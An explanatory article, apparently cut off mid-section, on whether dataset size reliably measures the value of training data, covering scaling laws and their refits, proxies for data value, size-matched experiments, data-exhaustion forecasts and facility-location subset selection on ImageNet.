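# Is Dataset Size a Reliable Measure of Training-Data Value?

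## What it means to value training data by its size

A machine-learning model learns from examples, which developers gather into a training set. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples well. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs, and a language model learns from text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the model can practise predicting each token from the ones before it. People usually measure training data by counting the examples or tokens. The best-known scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation, also account for the data only by its count. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) observe in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* that governments and businesses have made major decisions based on scaling laws.

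Developers test a model on a test set, a collection of examples that they kept out of training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method. The test set is meant to serve as a fresh sample, so that the model's score on it estimates how the model will do on new cases. Training data from the open web can contain copies of test examples, which developers have to remove to keep the sample fresh. For *DataComp*, a benchmark for datasets of images with captions, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) ran a duplicate detector over 16.8 billion downloaded pairs and removed the about 3% that it flagged as near-copies of images in their test sets.

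Test accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. Test loss is a finer measure, most commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the test set. If two classifiers label a photograph correctly, but one gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, they have the same accuracy on that photograph, but their losses are about 0.11 and 0.51. Higher accuracy and lower loss are better, but the dataset that produces the higher accuracy may not produce the lower loss.

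### The value of a whole set

With a test in hand, "how good are these data?" becomes something one can measure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, a system for assessing data before a sale, define the value of a dataset *D* as the improvement it brings:

V(D, T, f) = U(T, f_D) − U(T, f)

Here *T* is the test set, *f* is the model before training on the new data, *f_D* is that model after training on *D*, and *U* is any score for which higher is better, such as accuracy or negative loss. If a model scores 70% before training on the new data and 74% afterwards, the data are worth four points on that test. When every candidate model starts from the same untrained state, the second term is the same for all datasets and can be ignored when comparing them. A dataset's value is then how well a given model performs on a given test after training on the dataset in a given way.

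Ghorbani and Zou (2019) argue in *Data Shapley* that the value of data is meaningful only when the training data, learning algorithm and performance metric are all specified. Some examples could matter more to a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) than to a neural network. The choice of test also matters, because flaws in the test affect a dataset's measured value. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes long-standing complaints that researchers overfit to popular benchmarks and that benchmark results often don't carry over to the real world.

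Value in this sense belongs to the set as a whole. Mathematicians call a rule that assigns a number to every possible subset of a collection a set function. If *f(S)* now stands for the value of a training set *S*, then adding an example *s* brings a gain of *f(S ∪ {s}) − f(S)*, which depends on what *S* already contains. A tenth photograph of the same robin adds little to the first nine, though it might add a lot to a collection with no robins in it. Bilmes and colleagues work with submodular set functions, which have diminishing returns throughout, meaning that an example never adds more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set inside it.

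A measure based on size is also a set function, and Bilmes and colleagues prove that common scaling laws, viewed as set functions, are submodular. They are among the simplest submodular functions because the value of *S* depends only on how many members *S* has. Adding any example outside *S* therefore brings the same gain, whether it is the tenth robin or the first owl. A pool of *n* examples has 2ⁿ subsets, but a measure based on size can give them at most *n* + 1 different values, which does no harm if subsets of equal size perform alike.

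Data valuation assigns a value to each example or contributor within a dataset. *Data Shapley* does this by averaging what an example adds to the many possible subsets of the other examples. Data appraisal instead estimates the value of a whole dataset, usually before anyone pays for it or trains on it. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) explains that appraisal is hard because the buyer needs to judge the data before acquiring them, while the seller does not want to share them without a formal agreement. The number of examples is one of the few facts a seller can disclose without revealing the data, which helps to explain its appeal as a measure of value.

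### Distinct examples, samples seen and compute

"How much data?" can refer to at least two different counts, and people often confuse both with the amount of computation. Dataset size, strictly, is the number of distinct examples or tokens, not counting repeats. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) gives the example of a learner who studies 100 different bird photographs and so has a training set of 100, however often they review them. The unit varies with the field, and might be tokens for text, pictures for images or clips for video, so counts from different fields can't be compared directly.

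Samples seen is the number of examples or tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, so samples seen equals dataset size multiplied by the number of epochs.

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a given model, it rises in proportion to the number of samples seen, so researchers often state a compute budget as a number of samples. Across models, it also depends on the model's size. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard approximation for language models, 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters that processes 100 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, whether those are 100 billion different tokens or 10 billion tokens processed ten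 times.

The size of a dataset is different from the number of samples a model sees in training, because samples can repeat. Bilmes and colleagues trained the same small image classifier on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in a thousand categories. Some subsets had 5% of the photographs (60,000) and others had 20% (240,000). In one group of runs, every model saw 4 million samples, which is about 67 epochs on the smaller subsets and about 17 on the larger ones. These runs used the same compute, though the datasets differed fourfold in size. Reporting only the 4 million samples would hide that difference, while reporting only the dataset sizes could suggest that one model had done four times as much training. Neither figure is enough to tell whether seeing one photograph 67 times is worth as much as seeing four photographs 17 times each.

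All three quantities vary separately across the models that Gadre and colleagues list for comparison. These are CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, trained on two public datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The number of epochs here is the number of samples seen divided by the dataset size.

| Training set and model | Distinct pairs | Samples seen | Epochs (approx.) | Compute (multiply-accumulate operations) |
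|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 0.4 billion | 13 billion | 32 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 2.3 billion | 13 billion | 6 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| LAION-2B, ViT-H/14 | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 15 | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| LAION-2B, ViT-g/14 | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 15 | 9.9 × 10²¹ |

Between the top two rows, the dataset grows almost sixfold while samples seen and compute stay the same. Between the bottom two, compute rises by half on the same data and the same number of samples because the model is bigger. In its public database, the research group Epoch AI records the number of datapoints separately from training compute, according to its *Epoch Database Guide*. The group now tracks more than 3,700 models, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reports.

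### What makes a proxy reliable

The direct way to learn a dataset's value is to train the full model on it and run the test. At the largest scale in *DataComp*, one run took 81 hours on 512 graphics processors, and a team with twenty candidate datasets would need twenty runs. So people use a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the dataset's value and is easier to measure. Size is the easiest proxy to measure. Others include the performance of a much smaller model trained on the same data, and surrogate scores, which are numbers computed from the data without a full training run.

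A proxy can be reliable in two senses, and Magnusson and colleagues measure each separately. Prediction error is the gap between the full model's performance as predicted by the proxy and its actual performance. Decision accuracy is the share of all dataset pairs for which the proxy picks the dataset that produces the better full model.

A proxy can rank datasets correctly while predicting their values poorly, or the reverse. Suppose three datasets lead to test accuracies of 60%, 61% and 70%. A proxy that predicts 40%, 41% and 50% ranks them perfectly, though every prediction is twenty points too low. A second proxy that predicts 61%, 60% and 70% is never off by more than one point, but it puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. A buyer choosing between datasets can tolerate the first proxy's errors, while a company estimating whether a training run will pay for itself would much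 prefer the second. Dataset size alone only ranks larger datasets above smaller ones, and it needs a fitted formula to predict an accuracy or loss. It cannot rank datasets of equal size.

A proxy with high decision accuracy can still lead to a bad choice. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) asks how much a person could lose, in the worst case, by choosing with an evaluator whose agreement with reality is known. Of 51 correlations printed in eleven robotics papers, none could guarantee that choosing the best-scored candidate on each task would come within five points of the best possible choice. The same problem can arise with datasets. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 bodies of text, which make 300 pairs. If a proxy ranked them all correctly except that it put the worst one first, it would get 24 pairs wrong and 276 right, for a decision accuracy of 92%. Anyone who bought its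 first choice would still get the worst dataset. This case is extreme, but decision accuracy alone does not rule it out.

Even "does better" needs a definition, because training involves chance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), a study of how to compare learning algorithms, compares the language models XLM-RoBERTa and BERT. On a single split of the data into training and test sets, XLM-RoBERTa beats BERT in roughly 70% to 85% of runs, but its training occasionally fails, which pulls its average below BERT's. Which model is better depends on whether one judges them by how often they win or by their average score. *DataDecide* ranks datasets by the mean of three runs.

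### The logic of a size-matched comparison

An experimenter can test whether size determines the value of training data by training models on size-matched subsets. These are training sets drawn from the same pool, with the same number of examples, that differ only in which examples they contain. Size is an adequate measure of their value if the models score alike, but if the scores differ by more than chance would produce, something other than size is responsible.

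The inference holds only if nothing else changed. The test set and the model must be the same, since a larger model might do better on any data, and so must the number of samples seen in training. Samples seen match automatically when the subsets are the same size and every run has the same number of epochs, but matching them becomes the main difficulty when sizes differ. If Bilmes and colleagues had trained for 17 epochs at both of their ImageNet sizes, the model would have seen about 1 million samples with the smaller set and 4 million with the larger, and a gap in accuracy would have combined the effects of data and compute. Gadre and colleagues fix samples seen for the same reason. At their largest scale, a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs gets two passes and one of 3.2 billion gets four. They consider matching datasets on size alone a natural but flawed way to run a benchmark, because the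 final size is itself a choice. They think dataset builders are really constrained by the pool available for filtering and the compute available for training.

Non-specialists are most likely to overlook the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the schedule varies it over the run, usually shrinking it towards the end. A schedule designed for a long run works badly in a short one. Bilmes and colleagues therefore kept every other setting constant but set the schedule according to the total number of samples seen, so runs with equal budgets share a schedule.

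Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that each dataset should be compared under the training settings that suit it best, rather than under identical settings, since a company training a large model would tune the settings anyway. They trained a small language model on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and on a version of it with more of the duplicates removed. At one ordinary learning rate, the original did better on both test loss and a set of benchmark tasks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Tuning the settings for each dataset measures what it can do at its best. A size-matched result at a single learning rate is good evidence about that recipe, but leaves some doubt over whether the ranking would hold after tuning.

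Experiments also need to control for chance. Two runs on identical data get different scores because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between such runs reached two percentage points of accuracy for some datasets, even at the largest model size. With that much noise, a one-point gap between two single runs would mean very little, so careful experimenters repeat each run with several random seeds.

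The converse experiment varies size and holds composition constant. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes one version, which shuffles the full training set once and then takes the first 128 sequences of text, the first 256, and so on, doubling up to 131,072. Each set contains all the smaller ones and is a random sample from the same source. This design measures the value of adding more of the same kind of data, but it cannot compare a large set of one kind with a small set of another.

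A single pair of equal-sized datasets with clearly different scores is enough to refute the claim that size determines value, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are. How the datasets were chosen matters a great deal, because an experimenter who searches a pool for its best and worst subsets will find wider gaps than a buyer is likely to see when comparing two ordinary datasets.

There are three competing views on whether size measures the value of training data. The first is that size is a good enough measure, because performance improves predictably as data grow, and differences between datasets of the same size are minor or disappear at scale. The second is that which examples a dataset contains can matter more than how many there are, so a small dataset may beat a much larger one. The third is that a dataset has no single value that size or any other measure could capture, because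 its worth depends on the model, the compute budget and the data its owner already holds.

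## The case for size: predictable gains from more data

The view that size is a good enough measure rests on the finding, repeated in many kinds of data, that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training set grows. Researchers can fit the curve to small training runs and use it to predict the error of larger ones, and all they need to know about the data is how much there is.

### From learning curves to a scaling law

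Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the curve of error against dataset size in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took random portions of each training set, each roughly double the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, their image classifiers did no better than guessing. Beyond that point the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. A doubling cut the share of wrong answers by about 19% in image classification, but cut the loss by only about 4% in models that predict the next word. Better model designs lowered the curve but left its steepness almost unchanged, which suggests that the steepness depends mainly on the task and the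 data.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar curves for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, using between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model was limited by lack of data, its loss fell in proportion to D^−0.095, where *D* is the number of tokens, so doubling the dataset cut the loss by about 6%. They also combined model size and dataset size in a single formula, and *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) does the same for a range of vision and language tasks.

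The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters. The first term, *E*, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every next word. The second is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The third, the data term, is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

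Strictly, *D* is the number of tokens processed in training. Hoffmann and colleagues fit the formula to runs of less than one epoch, so this number equaled the dataset size. A developer therefore can't use the formula to estimate the value of a second pass over the same text.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and processed over four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion against 300 billion). It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%. The result persuaded many people that the quantity of data mattered more than they had thought. Developers still use the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter,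 though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) have since revised the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph, and refitted the formula. The new constants differ from the original ones for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting software had also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This mistake explains why the original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods and the revised formula give about 20.

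### What doubling the data does

Doubling *D* multiplies the data term by 2^−β, which cuts it by 18% with the original β of 0.2849 and by 22% with the revised β of 0.3658. The other two terms don't change.

| Training tokens | Data term, original constants (B = 410.7) | Data term, revised constants (B = 2,085.43) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.302 | 0.197 |
| 200 billion | 0.248 | 0.153 |
| 400 billion | 0.203 | 0.119 |
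| 800 billion | 0.167 | 0.092 |

With the revised constants, the first doubling of the data lowers the loss by 0.044, the second by 0.034 and the third by 0.027, even though each doubling adds twice as many tokens as the one before. Halving the data term requires 6.7 times as much data with the revised constants, or 11.4 times with the original ones.

For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the two sets of constants predict almost the same total loss, just under 2.4. But the part of that loss that more data could remove is 0.30 under the original constants and 0.20 under the revised ones, a difference that would matter a good deal to someone deciding what to pay for more text. Even the revised figures are uncertain, since the standard error of *B* is 1,293, more than half of its estimated value. A formula can predict losses well within the range of the experiments and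 still leave real doubt about how much the next trillion tokens would reduce the loss.

Researchers still widely use this fitting method, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). The formula also holds up reasonably well. *Skaling* (2026) tests it against a newer formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws. On one large set of training runs, the older formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the newer one for 99.8%. The gap was wider when the formulas were used to predict results for datasets larger than those they were fitted to, and the newer formula had less than half the error of the older one.

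### Why random subsets of one source behave alike

Dataset size can work as a measure of value only if datasets of the same size are otherwise similar. Statistics gives a good reason to expect this when the datasets are random samples from one source.

If 10% of the photographs in a pool are blurred, a random sample of 1,000 will usually have between 9% and 11% blurred photographs, and a random sample of 100,000 between 9.9% and 10.1%. The typical deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The same is true for the share of wrong labels, near-duplicates, owls, or anything else that could affect what a model learns. Two large random samples will therefore contain different photographs, but in nearly the same proportions. A pool has very many subsets that don't resemble it, but a large random sample will almost never be one of them.

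*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses a toy model to show how the number of training items can be enough to predict the error. Labelled items, such as words, arrive one at a time, each drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner memorises every item and makes errors only on items it has never seen. If item *i* has probability θᵢ, the chance that it is missing from the first *n* draws and then appears on the next is θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ. The expected error is the sum of this quantity over all items, so for a given distribution it depends only on *n*.

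Word frequencies in real text roughly follow Zipf's law, which means that an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. In Hutter's model, this makes the error fall as a power of *n*. If frequency falls with the square of rank, for example, the error falls with the square root of *n*, so four times as much data halves it. Other distributions produce different curves. Hutter also finds that the error at any single step is noisy, but the average over all steps so far becomes more reliable as *n* grows, so one long run is enough to show the curve. The model is only suggestive because real networks generalise as well as memorise, but it clearly explains why power laws might be so common.

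*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* illustrates the gains from more data on a very small scale, using a one-layer language model with 2.4 million trainable parameters and random subsets of a collection of news articles. In subsets of 4,096 sequences (about 3% of the collection) or more, token frequencies were almost the same as in the whole collection. The study then trained the model for one epoch on five different random samples at each size. The average loss was 6.61 with 32,768 sequences and 6.34 with 65,536. The standard deviations between samples were only 0.05 and 0.03, so doubling the data affected the loss far more than the choice of sample did. Bilmes and colleagues also found on ImageNet that ten random subsets of each size scored almost alike.

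The news study also shows how quickly returns can diminish. In runs of 150 epochs, training on about 30% of the data gave 90% of the accuracy of training on all of it, and took 32 hours instead of 123. The larger subsets in these runs got more compute as well as more data. When every subset got the same number of training steps, the gains levelled off sooner, and the largest subsets no longer brought a consistent improvement. Token count predicted the model's performance much better when compute grew with the data.

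### Size as a theory of value

The scaling law can also serve as a rule for appraising data. Bilmes and colleagues hold the model's size fixed and turn the loss upside down, so that higher is better. The value of a dataset *S* is then

V(S) = c − B/|S|^β

where |*S*| is the number of examples in *S* and *c* is a constant that covers everything else. This function is submodular, so if a set *X* lies inside a larger set *Y*, and *s* is an example in neither, then

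V(X ∪ {s}) − V(X) ≥ V(Y ∪ {s}) − V(Y)

Adding *s* to the smaller set helps at least as much as adding it to the larger one, because the curve B/|S|^β flattens as the set grows.

The gain from more data can depend heavily on how much a developer already has. By the revised constants, a further 100 billion tokens from the same source would lower the loss by 0.044 for a developer who already has 100 billion, but by only 0.003 for one who has a trillion. The first developer gains about fifteen times as much from the same data. So a flat price per token, the most obvious way to sell data by size, doesn't follow from the scaling law. A seller who used the law to measure value would charge by the expected gain, and would need to know how much data the buyer already has.

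*V* implies that all samples of a given size are equally valuable, which Bilmes and colleagues consider highly unlikely. They see size as a proxy for the task-relevant information in the data, and think people accept a less accurate measure because a count is so easy to scale up. A defender of counting can reply that the differences between individual examples average out over billions of draws. They do in a random sample, but a deliberate selection could be better or worse than average throughout. Some researchers also expect size to matter more as compute grows, because a model trained for longer on a small dataset has to repeat each example more often and learns less each time.

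### Why people count

Dataset size is a rough measure of value, but it can still be the right one to use because the alternatives take much more computation. Counting a dataset's tokens takes one pass with ordinary software, while measuring its value directly takes a full training run. A buyer, a seller and a regulator who use the same software will also get the same count, without having to agree on a model or a test.

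*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) argues that tokens are a better unit than words or bytes. Some languages don't put spaces between words, and computer code has no clear words. A file's size in bytes can change many times over depending on how it is compressed. Token counts also vary with the software that splits the text, and common versions produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte. That difference could easily determine which of two similar collections counts as larger, but it matters little when one collection is a hundred times the size of the other.

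Counts are most useful to a developer deciding whether to collect more of the same data, and Hestness and colleagues recommend using their curves for this. A company with 100,000 transcribed recordings can train models on random samples of 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000, check that the error falls in a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extend the line to 200,000. It can then compare the predicted improvement with the cost of transcribing another 100,000. The company doesn't need to know what makes a recording valuable, as long as the new recordings resemble the old ones.

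### Counts in law and in forecasts

The EU AI Act uses a token count as evidence of how powerful a model is. Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model matches the capabilities or impact of the most advanced models. One criterion is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". Quality is listed first, but the only example of a measure, tokens, is a measure of size. The European Commission can use such criteria to designate models as posing systemic risk when its main test does not capture them.

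That test is a threshold of training compute, which a recital of the EU AI Act describes as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. Compute rises with the number of tokens a model processes, so the quantity of data affects the main test too, although repeated tokens add as much compute as new ones. Using a count this way is easier to defend than using it to set a price, because a regulator wants to know which models deserve a closer look and can examine other criteria before deciding.

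Forecasters count tokens to estimate when developers will run short of human-written text. Villalobos and colleagues compare the demand for text with the stock of it. For demand, they find that the datasets behind notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that the largest had reached around 10 trillion tokens. They combine this trend with a second projection based on compute. If training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes compute *C* = 6*ND*, and developers use 20 tokens per parameter, then *D* = √(20*C*/6). A hundredfold increase in compute would therefore require ten times as much text.

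To estimate the supply of text, they start from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with around 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimate 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Epoch AI, which published the forecast, adjusts this raw count for quality and repetition. Developers would discard much of the text on the web, so Epoch AI assumes, based on filtering experiments, that between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated text is usable without much loss of performance. It then adjusts upwards, because developers can train on the same text several times. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text, but the upper figure would require a very wasteful training run, so Epoch AI caps the multiplier at 5.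 For instance, if 20% of the text were usable and repetition tripled its worth, the 510 trillion raw tokens would become about 306 trillion effective ones. Epoch AI estimates the adjusted stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The forecast is that, if past trends continue, developers will have used the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. Developers can make models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, but this would use up the stock about a year sooner.

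These adjustments go beyond a raw count, but they still keep or discard whole documents and count every remaining token equally. Other researchers have added terms for quality and repetition to the scaling laws themselves. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that better data selection will change the outlook much. They cite one study in which discarding poor text helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another in which careful selection was worth about as much as 20% more data. If gains of that size are typical, they matter little to a forecast whose interval spans a factor of ten, though they might matter to a company about to buy a particular dataset.

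### The assumption of a common source

The experiments behind the scaling laws mostly compare larger and smaller samples of the same data. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each training set so that every portion would resemble the whole. Hoffmann and colleagues derive their data term by treating the training text as a sample from the distribution on which they define the loss. They also trained Chinchilla on the same collection of text as Gopher, mixed in slightly different proportions.

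The law seems to give a similar division of a compute budget between parameters and tokens for different data sources. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a collection of web text, and on computer code from GitHub, and again found that developers should increase model size and training tokens in roughly equal proportion. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that about 20 tokens per parameter is also close to the best ratio on the Pile, a mixture of text from many sources. But the same division can be best for two collections that are not equally valuable. If one had the same β as the other but twice the *B*, a developer would need 6.7 times as many of its tokens to bring the data term down to the same level. The best division may also vary somewhat with data quality, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better data required fewer tokens per parameter.

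Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web text and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other kinds of writing. Loss was higher on these than on web text by a roughly constant amount, and the two losses fell together. The gains from adding more of the same training data therefore carry over to other kinds of text. But the training source stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether an equal number of tokens from a different source would have worked as well.

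Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets help only if the data are of high quality. Their formula reflects quality only through constants, which they fitted separately to each collection. A buyer who ranks two datasets by token count alone has to assume that the same constants apply to both, which is reasonable if both are random samples from one source.

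## The case for composition: equal-sized image subsets with very different accuracy

A large random sample resembles the pool it came from, but a deliberately chosen subset may not. To test how much selection can matter, Bilmes and colleagues picked some subsets of ImageNet to be as useful as possible and others to be as useless as possible, trained the same small classifier on each with the same compute, and compared the test accuracies. Among subsets of equal size, accuracy ranged smoothly from good to bad, and some subsets with 5% of the photographs gave higher accuracy than others with 20%.

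Training on every possible subset to find the best and worst is infeasible, because even a pool of 300 examples has more subsets than the observable universe has atoms. Bilmes and colleagues therefore needed a surrogate score that they could compute quickly and raise or lower. They tried several, and the facility location score worked best.

### The facility location score

Planners who can afford only a few warehouses try to place them so that every customer has one nearby. The facility location score applies the same idea to data, with the selected examples as the warehouses and the whole pool as the customers. If *V* is the pool, *A* is the selected subset and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between examples *i* and *j*, the score is

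f(A) = Σ_{j ∈ V} max_{i ∈ A} sᵢⱼ

The score is the sum of each pool example's similarity to its closest match in the selected subset, so it is high when everything in the pool has a close match there.

Suppose a pool has six photographs, three of accordions (a1, a2, a3) and three of owls (b1, b2, b3). Each photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to the others of its kind and 0.1 to those of the other kind. If the subset is {a1, a2, a3}, each accordion contributes 1 because it matches itself, and each owl contributes 0.1 because its best match is an accordion, for a total of 3.3. If the subset is {a1, b1}, those two photographs contribute 1 each and the other four contribute 0.9 each, for a total of 5.6.

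| Subset | Number of examples | Facility location score |
|---|---|---|
| {a1} | 1 | 3.1 |
| {a1, a2} | 2 | 3.2 |
| {a1, a2, a3} | 3 | 3.3 |
| {a1, b1} | 2 | 5.6 |
| All six | 6 | 6.0 |

Two examples score much higher than three, and almost as high as the whole pool. The score is submodular, like the scaling law, but the gain from a new example depends on which example it is. After a1, a second accordion adds 0.1, while a first owl adds 2.5.

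One way to build a high-scoring subset is to start with nothing and repeatedly add the example that raises the score most. This greedy procedure would choose one accordion and then one owl. *SubZeroCore* (Moser, Nauen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing training subsets, cites a classic proof that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the highest possible score for functions of this kind. The proof concerns only the score, so experiments are needed to determine whether a high-scoring subset also trains a better model.

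### Building good, random and poor subsets

Bilmes and colleagues measured how similar two photographs are by comparing their gradients for the last layer of a reference model. A photograph's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. Two photographs count as similar if they would change those parameters in similar directions, even if they don't look much alike to a person.

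They built the good subsets with the greedy procedure and the poor ones by running it in reverse, adding at each step the photograph that raised the score least. The reversed procedure isn't guaranteed to find the lowest possible score, but when they compared it with a much slower algorithm that has better guarantees, the scores were practically the same. They drew ten random subsets at each size (5%, 10% and 20% of ImageNet).

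A subset could do badly just because it had hardly any photographs of some categories. To rule this out, Bilmes and colleagues also built class-balanced versions, with exactly the same number of photographs from each of the thousand categories. A balanced 5% subset has about 60 photographs of accordions, 60 of stretchers, and so on. Any difference in accuracy between two balanced subsets of the same size has to come from which photographs of each category they contain.

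Every experiment trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, and tested it on ImageNet's standard 50,000 held-out photographs. In one group of experiments, they fixed the budget at 1, 2 or 4 million samples seen and trained on many subsets with scores from very low to very high. They filled the middle of this range with mixtures, for example by starting from a random selection and completing it with the reversed procedure. In another group, they varied the budget from 0.25 million to 32 million samples for the good, random and poor balanced subsets. With a 5% subset, the model trains on each photograph about four times at the smallest budget and roughly 500 times at the largest. With a subset of 20% of the pool, the largest budget covers each photograph about 130 times.

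### Results at equal size and equal compute

Among 10% subsets, with 4 million samples seen, the correlation between the facility location score and test accuracy was 0.917, or 0.930 with exact class balance. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit to the score accounts for 84% of the variation in accuracy in the first case and 86% in the second. Subset size cannot explain any of this variation, because all these subsets contained the same number of photographs.

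Class imbalance explains some of the harm in the poor subsets. Without the balancing rule, the reversed procedure produced much worse subsets, while the good and random ones hardly changed. Random subsets are fairly balanced anyway because ImageNet is, and a subset that covers the whole pool well has to include every class. But the poor subsets were still clearly worse when perfectly balanced, so balancing the classes is not enough to make a sample representative, although people often assume it is.

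At each of the three fixed budgets, some models trained on 5% of ImageNet beat models trained on 20%, both with and without class balance. This should never happen under the simple form of the scaling law, in which a dataset four times as large always has the higher value.

Among the good, random and poor subsets alike, larger subsets gave higher accuracy than smaller ones selected the same way. This fits the scaling-law evidence. Size is an unreliable guide when the larger set is also a worse selection.

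The good subsets stayed ahead of the poor ones over the whole 128-fold range of training budgets. At 32 million samples seen, the good balanced 5% subsets still beat the poor balanced 20% ones, even though models trained on the smaller subsets had seen each image about four times as often, and that repetition might have been expected to erase their lead. Compute was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Among subsets of equal size, some poor ones did worse with 4 million samples seen than good ones did with 1 million.

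Random subsets of the same size had almost the same facility location score and led to almost the same accuracy. An experimenter who drew only random subsets would see accuracy rise consistently with size and have no reason to suspect that much better and worse subsets existed. But ten draws at each size are too few to show how often an unusual subset turns up, and Bilmes and colleagues say that training on thousands was too expensive.

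Moser and colleagues compared several published methods for choosing a subset of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs in ten categories, and their results give an idea of how large the gaps can be. Herding picks photographs whose average resembles that of the pool, while *k*-center greedy repeatedly adds the photograph furthest from those already chosen.

| Share of CIFAR-10 kept | Accuracy with herding | Accuracy with *k*-center greedy | Gap in points |
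|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 75.2% | 87.3% | 12.1 |
| 60% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 1.1 |

With 0.1% of the photographs, neither model learned much. The gap was wide at 20% and then inevitably narrowed as the subsets grew to fill most of the pool, because two subsets that each contain 90% of the pool share at least 80% of it. A third method, based on gradients, reached only 71.1% with 20% of the photographs, about 16 points below *k*-center greedy. These methods were all designed to find good subsets, so differences this large can arise even when nobody is looking for a bad one.

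A larger subset can still beat a better-selected one. Herding, the weaker method, reached 90.9% accuracy with 60% of the photographs, while *k*-center greedy reached 87.3% with 20%.

### When more diversity lowers accuracy

Many people would guess that the good subsets were simply the most diverse. Bilmes and colleagues tested this with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of dissimilar examples in a set. To compute it, one writes the similarities between all the examples in a table, divides by the number of examples, and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which show how evenly the examples spread over different directions. The score is

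Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score of ten examples ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 10, if they have nothing in common. In the pool of accordions and owls, {a1, b1} has eigenvalues of 0.55 and 0.45, which give a score of 1.99. The three accordions have eigenvalues of about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03, which give a score of 1.34. The Vendi score therefore ranks {a1, b1} above the three accordions, as facility location does.

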